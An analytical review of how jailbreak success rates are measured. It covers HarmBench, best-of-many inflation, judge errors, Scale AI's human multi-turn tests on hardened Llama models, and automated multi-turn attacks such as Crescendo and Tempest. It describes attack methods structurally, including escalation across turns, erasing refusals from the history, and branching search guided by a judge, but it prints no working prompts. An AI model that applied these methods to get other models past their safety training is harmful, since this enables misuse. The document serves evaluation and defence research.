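# Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreak success on frontier AI models

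## What jailbreak success rates measure

Large language models will attempt almost any task a user describes, including ones their developers don't want them to do, such as writing malware or planning a harassment campaign. Developers therefore add safety training after a model has learned to predict text, tuning it on example answers and preference ratings until it recognises and refuses harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to produce the harmful content anyway.

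A single-turn attack consists of one message from the attacker and one reply from the model. In a multi-turn attack the attacker sends several messages in the same conversation and can respond to what comes back. Many multi-turn attacks work by escalation: they open with harmless requests and move by degrees towards the harmful one, and the best-known method of this kind is Crescendo. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's reply at turn *t* as

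r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}),

where q_t is the attacker's latest message and H_{t−1} is everything that both sides have written before it. In a single-turn attack H is empty. In a multi-turn attack the early replies may all be innocuous, since the attacker needs them only to build up a history in which the last request looks acceptable.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. To compute it, a tester needs a list of harmful goals, an attacker, a limit on the number of attempts, and a judge, which may be a person or a program. Changing any of these can move the rate by tens of percentage points even if the model stays the same. ASR is the basis for the common claim that automated one-message attacks succeed less often with each new model release, while human attackers who escalate over a conversation still succeed often.

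### HarmBench, a static single-turn benchmark

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to standardise these ingredients, because earlier papers had each used their own. Their list contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. Half of the text behaviours are plain, self-contained requests. The rest either ask for copyrighted material or give context before the request, such as a voter's profile followed by a request for a false message tailored to her. The list is the same for every model tested.

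The evaluation then runs in three steps. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more test cases, that is, messages to send. The target model answers each test case once, always choosing the most probable next word fragment, so that the same message always yields the same reply. Finally a classifier, itself a small language model tuned for the purpose, marks the reply 1 or 0. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* and a model *f*,

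ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y),

where x_1 to x_N are the test cases and *c* is the classifier's verdict. The published rates average this over behaviours. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even when it does it badly, so malware that would not run still counts. This rule keeps a model's willingness apart from its competence. Against human labels the classifier was right 93.2% of the time.

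Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found that success rates on a single model varied widely by attack. GPT-4 Turbo complied with 7.0% of the 200 plain requests when the tester asked directly. Wrapping the requests in jailbreak templates circulated online lowered the rate to 1.5%. TAP-Transfer, an automated method in which one model searches for wordings that work on GPT-4 and the tester reuses them on other models, reached 81.9%. The model, goals and judge were the same in all three cases, so a single-turn success rate for GPT-4 Turbo means little unless the attack is named.

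Averaging over templates also affects the success rate. If only one of ten templates works for a goal, that goal counts as a tenth of a success under the formula above, but it would be a full success for an attacker who could try all ten and keep the best result.

### What repeated attempts do to the rate

Most published rates follow the more generous rule, which counts a goal as reached if any one of many attempts worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes "attack success rate" a misleading name, since the figure usually gives the fraction of goals the attacker reached rather than the fraction of attempts that worked.

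Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with ten attempts, about 60% with 90, and 98% with 392.

The last figure comes from a real comparison. Earlier researchers had reported that their attack on the open model Llama 2 succeeded on 89% of goals, against 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the first method had drawn 392 replies per goal, while the rival had drawn only one. They then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted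 as a success. In another group's study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and the formula can mislead in either direction. An attacker who rewords a request after reading a refusal changes *p* for the next attempt, presumably raising it if the attacker is skilled. The turns of one conversation are even less independent because they share a history. If a model always picks its most probable reply, sending it the same message many times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) makes genuinely different attempts a condition for reading any best-of-many score as an attacker's success rate.

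Goals also differ in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. They found that the formula described each prompt well, but on most models the average over prompts climbed far more slowly because a minority of prompts had tiny success probabilities. In an extreme case, 10 goals out of 100 have p = 0.1 and the other 90 have p = 0. The average is again 0.01, but after 90 attempts the attacker has reached about 10% of the goals, not the 60% that the formula predicts from the average. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the slower climb with a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the fit is not clean. Either way, evaluators can't safely calculate a fifty-attempt rate from a one-attempt rate and have to run the fifty attempts.

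*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter rule, under which a goal counts as achieved only if every attempt succeeds. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, each with success probability p = 0.9, they are almost certain to succeed under the usual rule, which requires only one success, but have a 35% chance under the stricter rule.

### Judges and their mistakes

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks on three small open models with several judges. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a 96.0% success rate under a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. In 31 of 50 replies, one of the models only translated the request back into English. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), also based on small models, concludes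 that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

Better judges still miss some successful jailbreaks or flag failed ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested several judges on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the successful jailbreaks, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false alarm. General-purpose chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the successes.

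If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the balance of false positives and false negatives differs. The same could happen between two test conditions on one model. If a judge is more likely to wrongly count a reply as a success when it ends a long conversation than when it answers a single message, part of the measured multi-turn effect will be judge error. Multi-turn results can depend heavily on how success is judged. Zhang and colleagues took a multi-turn attack that scored 86.8% on GPT-4o by its own judge and found that the rate fell to 17.6% when they counted only the successes that three judges agreed on.

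Large attempt budgets make judging errors worse, because false positives accumulate across attempts just as true ones do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, has a 60% chance of flagging at least one in 90. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies per goal before counting the goal as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times, the success rate was 100% by the phrase check, 50% by the grading model, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand.

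### Four differences at once

The common claim sets "automated single-turn" attacks against "human multi-turn" ones. An early example of the comparison is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), in which expert testers in a chat window did markedly better than six automated attacks. The two labels differ in the number of turns and in who attacks. They usually also differ in whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that it changes according to how the target responds, and in how much effort the attacker may spend on a goal. Existing attacks mix the first three of these freely:

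| Attack | Messages per conversation | Who writes them | Reacts to the model's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request from a fixed list | One | People, in advance | No |
| Jailbreak template from the internet | One | People, in advance | No |
| PAIR, an automated search | One per attempt | Another model | Yes, between attempts |
| Crescendo, automated | Several | Another model | Yes, within the conversation |
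| Expert testers in a chat window | Several | People | Yes |

HarmBench's "human" attack (the second row) is a fixed set of texts rather than a person writing prompts live, which helps explain how it could do worse than asking plainly. PAIR sends only single messages, but like the human expert and unlike a fixed prompt set, it revises them after each failure.

Effort matters in all the rows and is the hardest of the four to see in a published rate. A GCG test case is a single message, a request followed by a string of optimised gibberish, but Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to make each one, even for small models. Zhang and colleagues ran the automated multi-turn attack XTeaming against GPT-5 with up to 50 exchanges per goal, and then with at most 10 exchanges, no restarts and a cap on retries. Its success rate dropped from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's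 rate barely changed under the same reduction, from 24.1% to 24.8%, so readers can't adjust for budget by applying a general discount.

When a human multi-turn test gives a higher success rate than a single-turn test, the conversation itself is only one possible reason. To attribute the difference to the number of turns, an experimenter would have to vary only that number and keep the attacker, the adaptation and the effort fixed.

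### A gap is not a trend

A gap is a model's multi-turn success rate minus its single-turn rate, in percentage points. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) report that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time with one message and 24.68% in conversation, a gap of about 22 points. They describe their work as a snapshot. A trend is the change in one rate across successive releases, measured with the same test each time. A gap on one date doesn't show whether the multi-turn rate is rising, falling or steady.

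Keeping a jailbreak test the same across model releases is difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a developer who, unknown to the testers, adds a benchmark's prompts to the training data for the next release. The score improves when the testers rerun the benchmark, but the two scores no longer measure the same thing. Any fixed set of prompts is vulnerable to this. Some commercial models are also served with filters that testers cannot turn off, as Mazeika and colleagues found with Claude and Gemini, so a lower success rate may reflect a new filter rather than a change in the model's training. When the attackers are human, the test also changes because people learn from one release to the next.

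The choice of summary can also mislead. In the invented numbers below, the single-turn rate falls in the same way in both cases, but the multi-turn rate stays flat in case A and halves in case B.

| Release | Single-turn | A: multi-turn | A: gap | A: ratio | B: multi-turn | B: gap | B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 40 | 3 | 60% | 40 | 3 |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 50 | 6 | 48% | 38 | 4.8 |
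| 3 | 5% | 60% | 55 | 12 | 38% | 33 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 2% | 60% | 58 | 30 | 30% | 28 | 15 |

In case A, multi-turn attacks go from three times as effective as single-turn attacks to thirty times as effective, but only because single-turn success falls. Multi-turn success is the same in the fourth release as in the first. In case B, the ratio grows fivefold even though both success rates fall and the gap between them narrows. Ratios with a small denominator are also sensitive to a few changed verdicts. On a list of 200 goals, a rate of 2% is four successes, and if the judge reversed two of those verdicts, the final ratio in case A would rise from 30 to 60.

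## Scale AI's 2024 test of human attackers against hardened models

The main early source for the claim about human attackers is an experiment that the data company Scale AI published in August 2024. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and seven colleagues used experienced human testers and six automated attacks to test versions of one small model that other researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. They reported that the human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences for which automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates in the single digits. Later papers repeated this claim, and *M2S* (2025) did so almost word for word.

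Developers of the defences had reported attack success rates near 0% on benchmarks of existing automated attacks, nearly all of which send one message. Li and colleagues suspected that the defences would do worse in conversations, which is how ordinary users interact with models. Few automated multi-turn attacks existed in mid-2024, so the researchers used human attackers. They set 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's test set as goals, excluding the copyright requests, and ran the models without input or output filters.

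### The four defences

All four defences started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and some refusal training of its own.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, devised the first, representation rerouting (RR). A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, before it picks each next word. RR trains a copy of the model whose activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original's, while those on ordinary text stay the same. The training minimises

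c_s · max(0, cos(a(x_s), a′(x_s))) + c_r · ‖a(x_r) − a′(x_r)‖,

where *a* and *a′* are the activations of the original and the copy, x_s is harmful text and x_r is ordinary text. The first term falls to zero once the two sets of activations for harmful text are at right angles. Training begins with all the weight on that term and ends with equal weight on both. When the finished model starts on a harmful reply, it tends to break down into gibberish.

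CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan AI, the company where several of RR's inventors work. It combines circuit breaking with other controls on the activations. Zou and colleagues tested it in ten conditions, from plain requests to attacks on the model's internals, and reported a 0.0% attack success rate in nine.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe latent adversarial training (LAT) in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. LAT alternates between two steps. A simulated attacker finds a small shift δ in the model's activations that makes a harmful reply more likely, and developers then train the model to give the harmless reply despite the shift. In the researchers' own tests of LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, six attacks succeeded between 0% and 6.8% of the time. They also tried to jailbreak the model by hand and found it relatively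 hard, though some prompts worked.

The fourth defence, DERTA, addresses a habit that models pick up from their training examples. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused a request, it did so within the first five word fragments in 478 cases out of 480. If an attack gets the model past its opening words, a refusal seldom follows. DERTA therefore trains a model to break off anywhere in a reply, by minimising

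−log P(r | q, h_{<k}) − Σ_t log P("sorry" | q, h_{<t}).

Here *q* is the harmful request, *r* is a safe reply and *h* is a harmful one. The first term trains the model to switch to the safe reply after a random number *k* of harmful word fragments, and the second trains it to apologise after any number of these fragments. The method cut the average attack success rate from 70.6% to 8.8% on a model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of the one Li and colleagues tested.

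### The attackers and the reviewers

Most of the testers had tested at least three frontier language models for their developers before release. All were native English speakers with university degrees, and a few had studied chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six testers worked on each defence. They used a chat interface and could choose among three levels of randomness for the model's replies. They could not see the model's internals or write the opening of its reply.

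Each goal went first to one tester, who had 30 minutes and then rated the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success. If it was a partial success, a second tester started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked every full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester had another 30 minutes, and a second reviewer judged the outcome. Testers could spend up to 90 minutes attacking one goal.

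GPT-4o, prompted with the same criteria, then served as a final filter and rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that the human reviewers had approved, depending on the defence. Without this filter, the success rate on RR would have been about 58% instead of the published 51.7%.

The six automated attacks all send single messages. Four of them (AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot) need only the model's output, while GCG and AutoPrompt use the model's internals to search for strings that trigger compliance. Li and colleagues ran all six at HarmBench's default settings. They also calculated a pooled score, counting a goal as reached if any of the six attacks reached it. They left out Crescendo, the closest automated counterpart to their human testers, because its code was not yet public.

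GPT-4o screened the replies to the automated attacks and flagged 630 for human review. The reviewers rejected 166 of these, often because the reply covered only part of the request or repeated the text supplied with it. They found no missed jailbreaks in a random sample of 100 replies that GPT-4o had cleared. The human attacks faced stricter review, since a tester, a reviewer and GPT-4o all had to agree. Judge error is therefore unlikely to explain the differences here, though it can badly inflate multi-turn rates in other studies.

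### Results by defence

The table gives success rates as percentages of the 240 goals, the human lead in percentage points, and the average time per successful human attack. Li and colleagues did not run automated attacks on CYGNET. The starred zeros come from Zou and colleagues.

| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, several turns | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six automated attacks, pooled | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0* |
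| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0* |
| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0* |
| Zero-Shot | 1.7 | 3.8 | 16.2 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8 | 0.0 | 34.2 | – |
| AutoDAN | 0.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 0.0* |
| Human lead over pooled attacks | 43.4 | 65.4 | 19.6 | not comparable |
| Minutes per human success | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

Human testers outperformed the pooled automated attacks on all three defences where the same team ran both. The well-known summary, that humans succeed more than 70% of the time where each automated attack has a single-digit success rate, fits only LAT and CYGNET. On RR, the testers reached just over half the goals. On DERTA, the automated attacks also did well, with a pooled success rate of 68.3%.

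DERTA may hardly count as a hardened model at this size. When Zou and colleagues attacked the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PAIR succeeded on 18.7% of goals and AutoDAN on 3.7%. In Scale AI's test, both attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against DERTA. The judges and settings differed, so the figures don't prove that DERTA made the model weaker, but they suggest that it gave little protection against these two attacks.

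The testers reached CYGNET through Gray Swan's programming interface, with the company's permission, between 27 July and 7 August 2024. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, may have differed from the one used for the published results of zero, so Li and colleagues advise against subtracting one figure from the other. The borrowed numbers have some indirect support because the two groups got similar results on RR. Zou and colleagues measured 7.5% for PAIR and 2.5% for GCG, and Scale AI measured 5.4% and 2.9%.

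CYGNET also has a circuit breaker that ends the conversation in the public chat window when it detects harmful content. Testers using the API could continue after it tripped. The 70.4% success rate (169 goals) counts only jailbreaks achieved before that point. Including the 17 additional goals achieved afterwards would raise the rate to 77.5%.

The average time of a successful attack was not clearly related to the success rate. RR resisted attacks most often, yet successful attacks on it were quicker than those on LAT or CYGNET. The averages exclude goals that testers failed to reach in the time allowed, so they understate how long the harder goals would take. Based on these averages, the 685 successes on the four defences took about 170 hours in total, not counting failed attempts or the reviewers' time.

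### When automated scores misrank defences

Li and colleagues found that automated scores could rank defences in the wrong order, which may matter more to a developer choosing between them than the exact success rates. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but human testers broke it on 70.4% of goals, compared with 51.7% for RR.

The borrowed zeros weaken this comparison less than they weaken the human attackers' lead, because each ranking comes from a single group's tests. Zou and colleagues ran the same automated attacks on both models, and Scale AI ran the same human procedure on both. With 240 goals per defence, a difference of nearly 19 points is also too large to be explained by chance in the choice of goals.

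The defences are harder to compare with each other because the group of testers changed over time and did not attack them all at once. Defences tested later faced people with more practice, and the published results don't correct for this. In a survey afterwards, one tester described a trick that worked very well on LAT but that they had not yet thought of when attacking CYGNET.

Only that one pair changes order. RR, LAT and DERTA rank the same under pooled automated attacks as under human attack, but the automated scores poorly predict the gaps between them under human attack. The pooled attacks reached 20 goals on RR and 24 on LAT, a difference of 4, while people reached 124 and 181, a difference of 57.

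Testers' survey responses suggest a possible reason why RR did better against people. They complained that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to restart or return to an earlier point. CYGNET could still hold a coherent conversation after its circuit breaker tripped, at least through the API. A model that cannot recover after its defence trips is harder to jailbreak over several turns, but it is also less useful to someone who trips the defence by accident. One tester wrote that, as a user, they would not want any of these models.

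### What the human lead consists of

Of the successful HarmBench attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. If that share holds for all 685 successes, about 57 took a single message. The extra turns may not have been necessary, because nobody asked the testers to keep to one message and they had no reason to be brief. In two of the sample conversations that Li and colleagues print, the opening messages do little more than supply a background text on which the request depends, and a single message could have held both the text and the request.

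Scale AI sorts the attackers' tactics into seven general types: asking outright, disguising the wording, placing the request in a fictional or urgent scenario, demanding a particular format, getting the model to echo or expand a harmful statement, supplying text that steers the reply, and spreading the request over several turns that each look harmless. Only the last by definition requires more than one turn. It worked on all four defences, but so did disguising the wording and asking outright.

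A single human "attempt" could include several conversations, because people could send as many messages as they liked within the 30 minutes and start again whenever a conversation went wrong. If each of ten independent conversations had, say, a 7% chance of success, at least one would reach the goal about 52% of the time, close to the human rate on RR.

Testers also applied what they learned on one goal to the next. One called a trick the "workhorse" of the DERTA project, and another used the same stylised input for many of the CYGNET submissions. When a favourite approach failed on LAT, testers found others. PAIR also revises its messages, but only within one goal, and the team did not adapt any of the automated attacks to each defence.

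The pooled score is an upper bound only for these six attacks at their default settings, though Li and colleagues call it an upper bound on automated success. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) had already reported a 100% success rate against RR, after three simple changes to an attack that alters the numbers representing the input text. An outsider using a chat window cannot make such an attack, so it falls outside the human test's conditions.

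Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers were testing defences with fixed prompts or with generic attacks given little computing power. They tuned attacks to each of 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and got past most more than 90% of the time. Against a defence that adds a protective prompt, an attack program trained by trial and error reached a 98% success rate on HarmBench. Part of human attackers' lead over automated attacks in 2024 may therefore reflect how little effort went into the automated ones.

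The experiment did not test people limited to one message or programs that held a conversation, so it cannot show how much of the human attackers' lead came from multiple turns, human skill, adaptation or effort. For future work, Li and colleagues suggest limiting testers to one turn or condensing their conversations into single messages. Later experiments have tried to isolate the effect of turns. The paper warns that its results "should not be viewed as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks". It adds that human testing costs orders of magnitude more and that a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

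The choice of models also limits the findings. An 8-billion-parameter model with a research defence was far from the frontier systems of 2024, and is even further from those that human testers attack in 2026. The testers also didn't attack the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the study doesn't measure how much the defences helped against people. A defence that humans beat on 75.4% of goals might have lowered the rate from, say, 95%, or might not have lowered it at all.

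The study also does not show a trend over time, because the team tested each defence once, in the summer of 2024, and none was a later release of another. The results are evidence of a large gap between two test conditions at that time, but the cause of the gap is unsettled.

### Recovering unlearned knowledge

The team also ran a smaller experiment on machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model rather than teach it to refuse. They applied an unlearning method, RMU, to the same Llama model. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology that could be used for weapons fell from 70.7% to 28.0%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its general knowledge score fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

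They then rewrote 43 of the questions so that the model had to answer in its own words. Human attackers recovered 51.2% of the answers, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined and 11.6% for the best single one, so the model evidently still had at least a good part of the knowledge.

The testers lacked training in biosecurity and had struggled to make progress in half an hour, so Li and colleagues lifted the main test's time limit, let them choose their questions, and stopped after 240 hours in total. Human graders marked the answers because HarmBench's criteria do not cover technical accuracy. The testers succeeded on 22 of 43 questions (51.2%), or about one for every 11 hours of testing. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, and 85.7% of them took more than one turn. Humans again had the higher success rate, but they had a lot of time, and Li and colleagues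 caution against comparing the rate with those from HarmBench.

### The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset

Scale AI compiled a dataset from the successful attacks, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), with 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, an average of between five and six prompts per conversation. Each entry records the main tactic, the time taken, the randomness setting and the tester's comments. The team told the defences' developers about the results before publication. It removed all the models' replies and conversations containing sensitive or export-controlled material, and Scale AI asks researchers to apply for access.

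Other researchers have used MHJ, a rare sample of attacks by skilled people, in ways the original test does not always support. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) takes it to show that skilled people exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that single-turn automation does not reproduce. The dataset contains only successful attacks, so it cannot show how often people failed or whether a program could have reached the same goals in one message. *M2S* instead condenses the conversations into single prompts.

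The testers wrote these messages in response to replies from four particular models, and the published set is static. A researcher who replays it on a newer model can learn whether the old conversations still work, but not whether a person could jailbreak that model by reading its refusals and trying something else.

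## Automated multi-turn attacks on frontier models, 2024 to 2026

Scale AI's comparison included no automated multi-turn attacks, although three Microsoft researchers had already published one, Crescendo, in April 2024. By the end of 2025, automated multi-turn attacks were jailbreaking large models about as often as Scale AI's human testers had, and in some tests more often.

Crescendo builds each request on what the model has just written, so no single message has to look harmful. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) attribute the attack's success to models' tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

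The researchers first tried the attack by hand on ten tasks, ranging from a drug recipe to a profane rant about inflation, with at most four attempts at each. Across seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3, they failed on one of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two others, the model complied but a filter on Google's Gemini service caught the reply.

GPT-4 then wrote the messages in an automated version of the attack. A program gave it a description of the method with worked examples, and GPT-4 read each reply before writing the next message. If the target refused, the program deleted the refused message and tried another, up to ten times, so the refusal never entered the conversation's history. On 50 requests from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, 56.2% of conversations succeeded on average with GPT-4 as the target, and 98% of the requests succeeded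 in at least one conversation out of ten. The figures for Gemini Pro were 82.6% and 100%. Under the same judge, PAIR, which keeps revising a single message, averaged 40.0% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini Pro.

That judge was also GPT-4, so the same model was the attacker, the judge and, in half of the comparison, the target. A second GPT-4 judge could overturn the first one's verdicts, mainly to count successes that the first had missed. The researchers checked only the top-scoring replies by hand.

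Russinovich and colleagues also replayed successful conversations on other models. The replayed messages still worked for most tasks, but less well than messages written for the new target, and for the two hardest tasks the success rate fell almost to zero. Conversations from Scale AI's dataset probably also work less well when replayed on other models.

Later researchers ran Crescendo against a model with circuit breakers, the type of defence that had held up best against Scale AI's testers. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of the automated attacks succeeded, close to the 51.7% of goals that human testers had reached. The studies used different goals and judges, and one figure counts attacks while the other counts goals, so the similarity is partly coincidental. *AMT-X* (2026) nevertheless credits later automated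 attackers with closing the gap Scale AI had found.

### Searching over several conversations

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) runs several conversations in parallel, whereas Crescendo follows one at a time. At each turn, an attacker model proposes several next messages, and the program sends each one in its own copy of the conversation. A judge model scores the replies from 0 to 10, with 10 counting as a jailbreak, and the program continues only the most promising copies, for up to five turns. A footnote in the paper credits an AI system with the main intellectual contribution, so AI was apparently used to design the attack as well as to run it.

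Tempest succeeded on all 100 harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench, a standard list, against GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 97% against GPT-4 and on 92% against Llama 3.1 70B. Zhou and Arel describe these results as coming from a single attempt per behaviour, but an attempt on GPT-4 took about 48 messages. When Tempest kept only one branch open at a time, its success rate against GPT-4 was 41%.

Using the same attacker model as Tempest, Crescendo achieved 31.7% of the goals on GPT-4 in one conversation and 70.9% in ten conversations totaling 60 messages. GOAT, another automated multi-turn attack, rose from 46.6% to 87.9% with the same increase in conversations. When the attacks use roughly equal numbers of messages, Tempest's lead over Crescendo shrinks from 65 points to 26, and its lead over GOAT is 9 points. Crescendo's results also show that some goals are harder than others. If every goal had the same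 31.7% chance of success in each conversation and the conversations were independent, ten conversations would have achieved 98% of the goals rather than 70.9%.

### Ten large models in December 2025

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Richard Young (2025) of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeated the experiment on ten newer models from eight developers. He used the same 100 behaviours as goals, with up to six branches per goal and five turns per branch. The models are large, but none is a closed GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The last column below gives the average number of messages sent to each target per goal, including those in abandoned branches.

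| Model | Parameters (billions) | Goals reached | Messages per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42% | 28.0 |

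The attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of the goals against six models and on 42% to 78% against four others. The study cost about $2,400, or just under $3 for each of its 839 successes. Scale AI's testers had needed about 15 minutes of skilled work per success, not counting time spent on failed attempts.

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, scored the replies and was also one of the targets. A goal counted as reached only if DeepSeek gave a reply the maximum harm score of 10, though harmful text with a disclaimer could still qualify. To check the scoring, Young had Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, judge a random sample of 500 conversations, but no person checked a sample. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of the conversations. In 74 cases only DeepSeek found a jailbreak, and in 32 only Llama Guard did, so by Llama Guard's standard DeepSeek's success rate on the sample was 8.4 points too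 high. Young concedes that the published rates may be slightly inflated but calls the bias conservative, which is incorrect because the bias makes attacks look more successful.

The search also stops as soon as the judge accepts a reply. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SEMA-Auto* that such an attack can exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the target's, particularly when the same judge supplies the final score. The risk is greatest when the judge has many replies to score, since each is a chance for a mistake. It scored about 80 replies per goal for each of the two GPT-OSS models and little more than one for Mistral Large 3.

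Young takes the results as evidence that developers' safety work in the eight months since the original paper had not fixed the weakness. But the two studies can't establish a trend, because they tested different models and used different attacker models. Young also misreports two details of the original paper. He names GPT-4 as the attacker, but Zhou and Arel used Mixtral, a smaller open model, and he gives the success rate for Llama 3.1 70B as 97% instead of 92%.

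#### Model size

The smallest model in the test and one with 56 times as many parameters both failed on every goal. Young reports a rank correlation of −0.12 between size and success rate, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with only ten models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.55. Differences between developers may also hide an effect of size. The only pair from one developer that differs in size, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, scored 78% and 73%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Russinovich and colleagues had found the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 very similar in their resistance to Crescendo. This evidence gives developers no reason to expect a larger model to be harder to jailbreak, though it doesn't prove that size is irrelevant.

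#### Extended reasoning

Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking have the same architecture and size, but Kimi K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers. The attack succeeded on 97% of goals against Kimi K2 and 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking. Young treats this difference as the effect of switching on reasoning in an otherwise identical model, but Moonshot AI released the two as separate models, so other differences in training may account for some of the 55-point gap.

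The search also sent Kimi K2 Thinking only 28 messages per goal, compared with about 80 for each GPT-OSS model, even though it failed on more than twice as many goals against Kimi. The program abandons branches that score poorly, so it may end a test early when a model refuses flatly from the start. More messages might have raised the 42% success rate. Young also cites studies in which reasoning made models easier to jailbreak, often with attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. He had only this one pair to compare.

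### Successes on the first message

Some of these multi-turn successes took only one attack message. Young does not report how many did for each model, but his totals imply a minimum for two of them. For Mistral Large 3, the 100 successful conversations contain 100 attack messages, so every one succeeded on its first turn. For Gemma 3 the total is 111, so at least 89 of the 100 took a single message. Together, the two models account for at least 189 single-message successes out of the 839 successes overall. The true number is probably a good deal higher, because Young reports first-turn success rates of 54% to 72% for the three approaches that worked best as an opening.

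If the program had been limited to one message per conversation, it would still have scored 100% on Mistral Large 3 and at least 89% on Gemma 3, so multiple turns added nothing on the first model and at most 11 points on the second. A capable attacker model beat both by writing a new message for each goal. The program hardly needed its parallel branches on Mistral Large 3 either. It sent only 115 messages in total, so it must have achieved at least 85 goals with the first message.

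Persistence probably contributed more to the results for the four more resistant models, but the published averages don't show how much of it came from continuing a conversation. Young lists an "average turns to jailbreak" of 22.7 for MiniMax M2, although no branch could run longer than five turns. The figure is the number of stored messages divided by all 100 goals, including failures, so it measures search effort rather than the length of a successful conversation.

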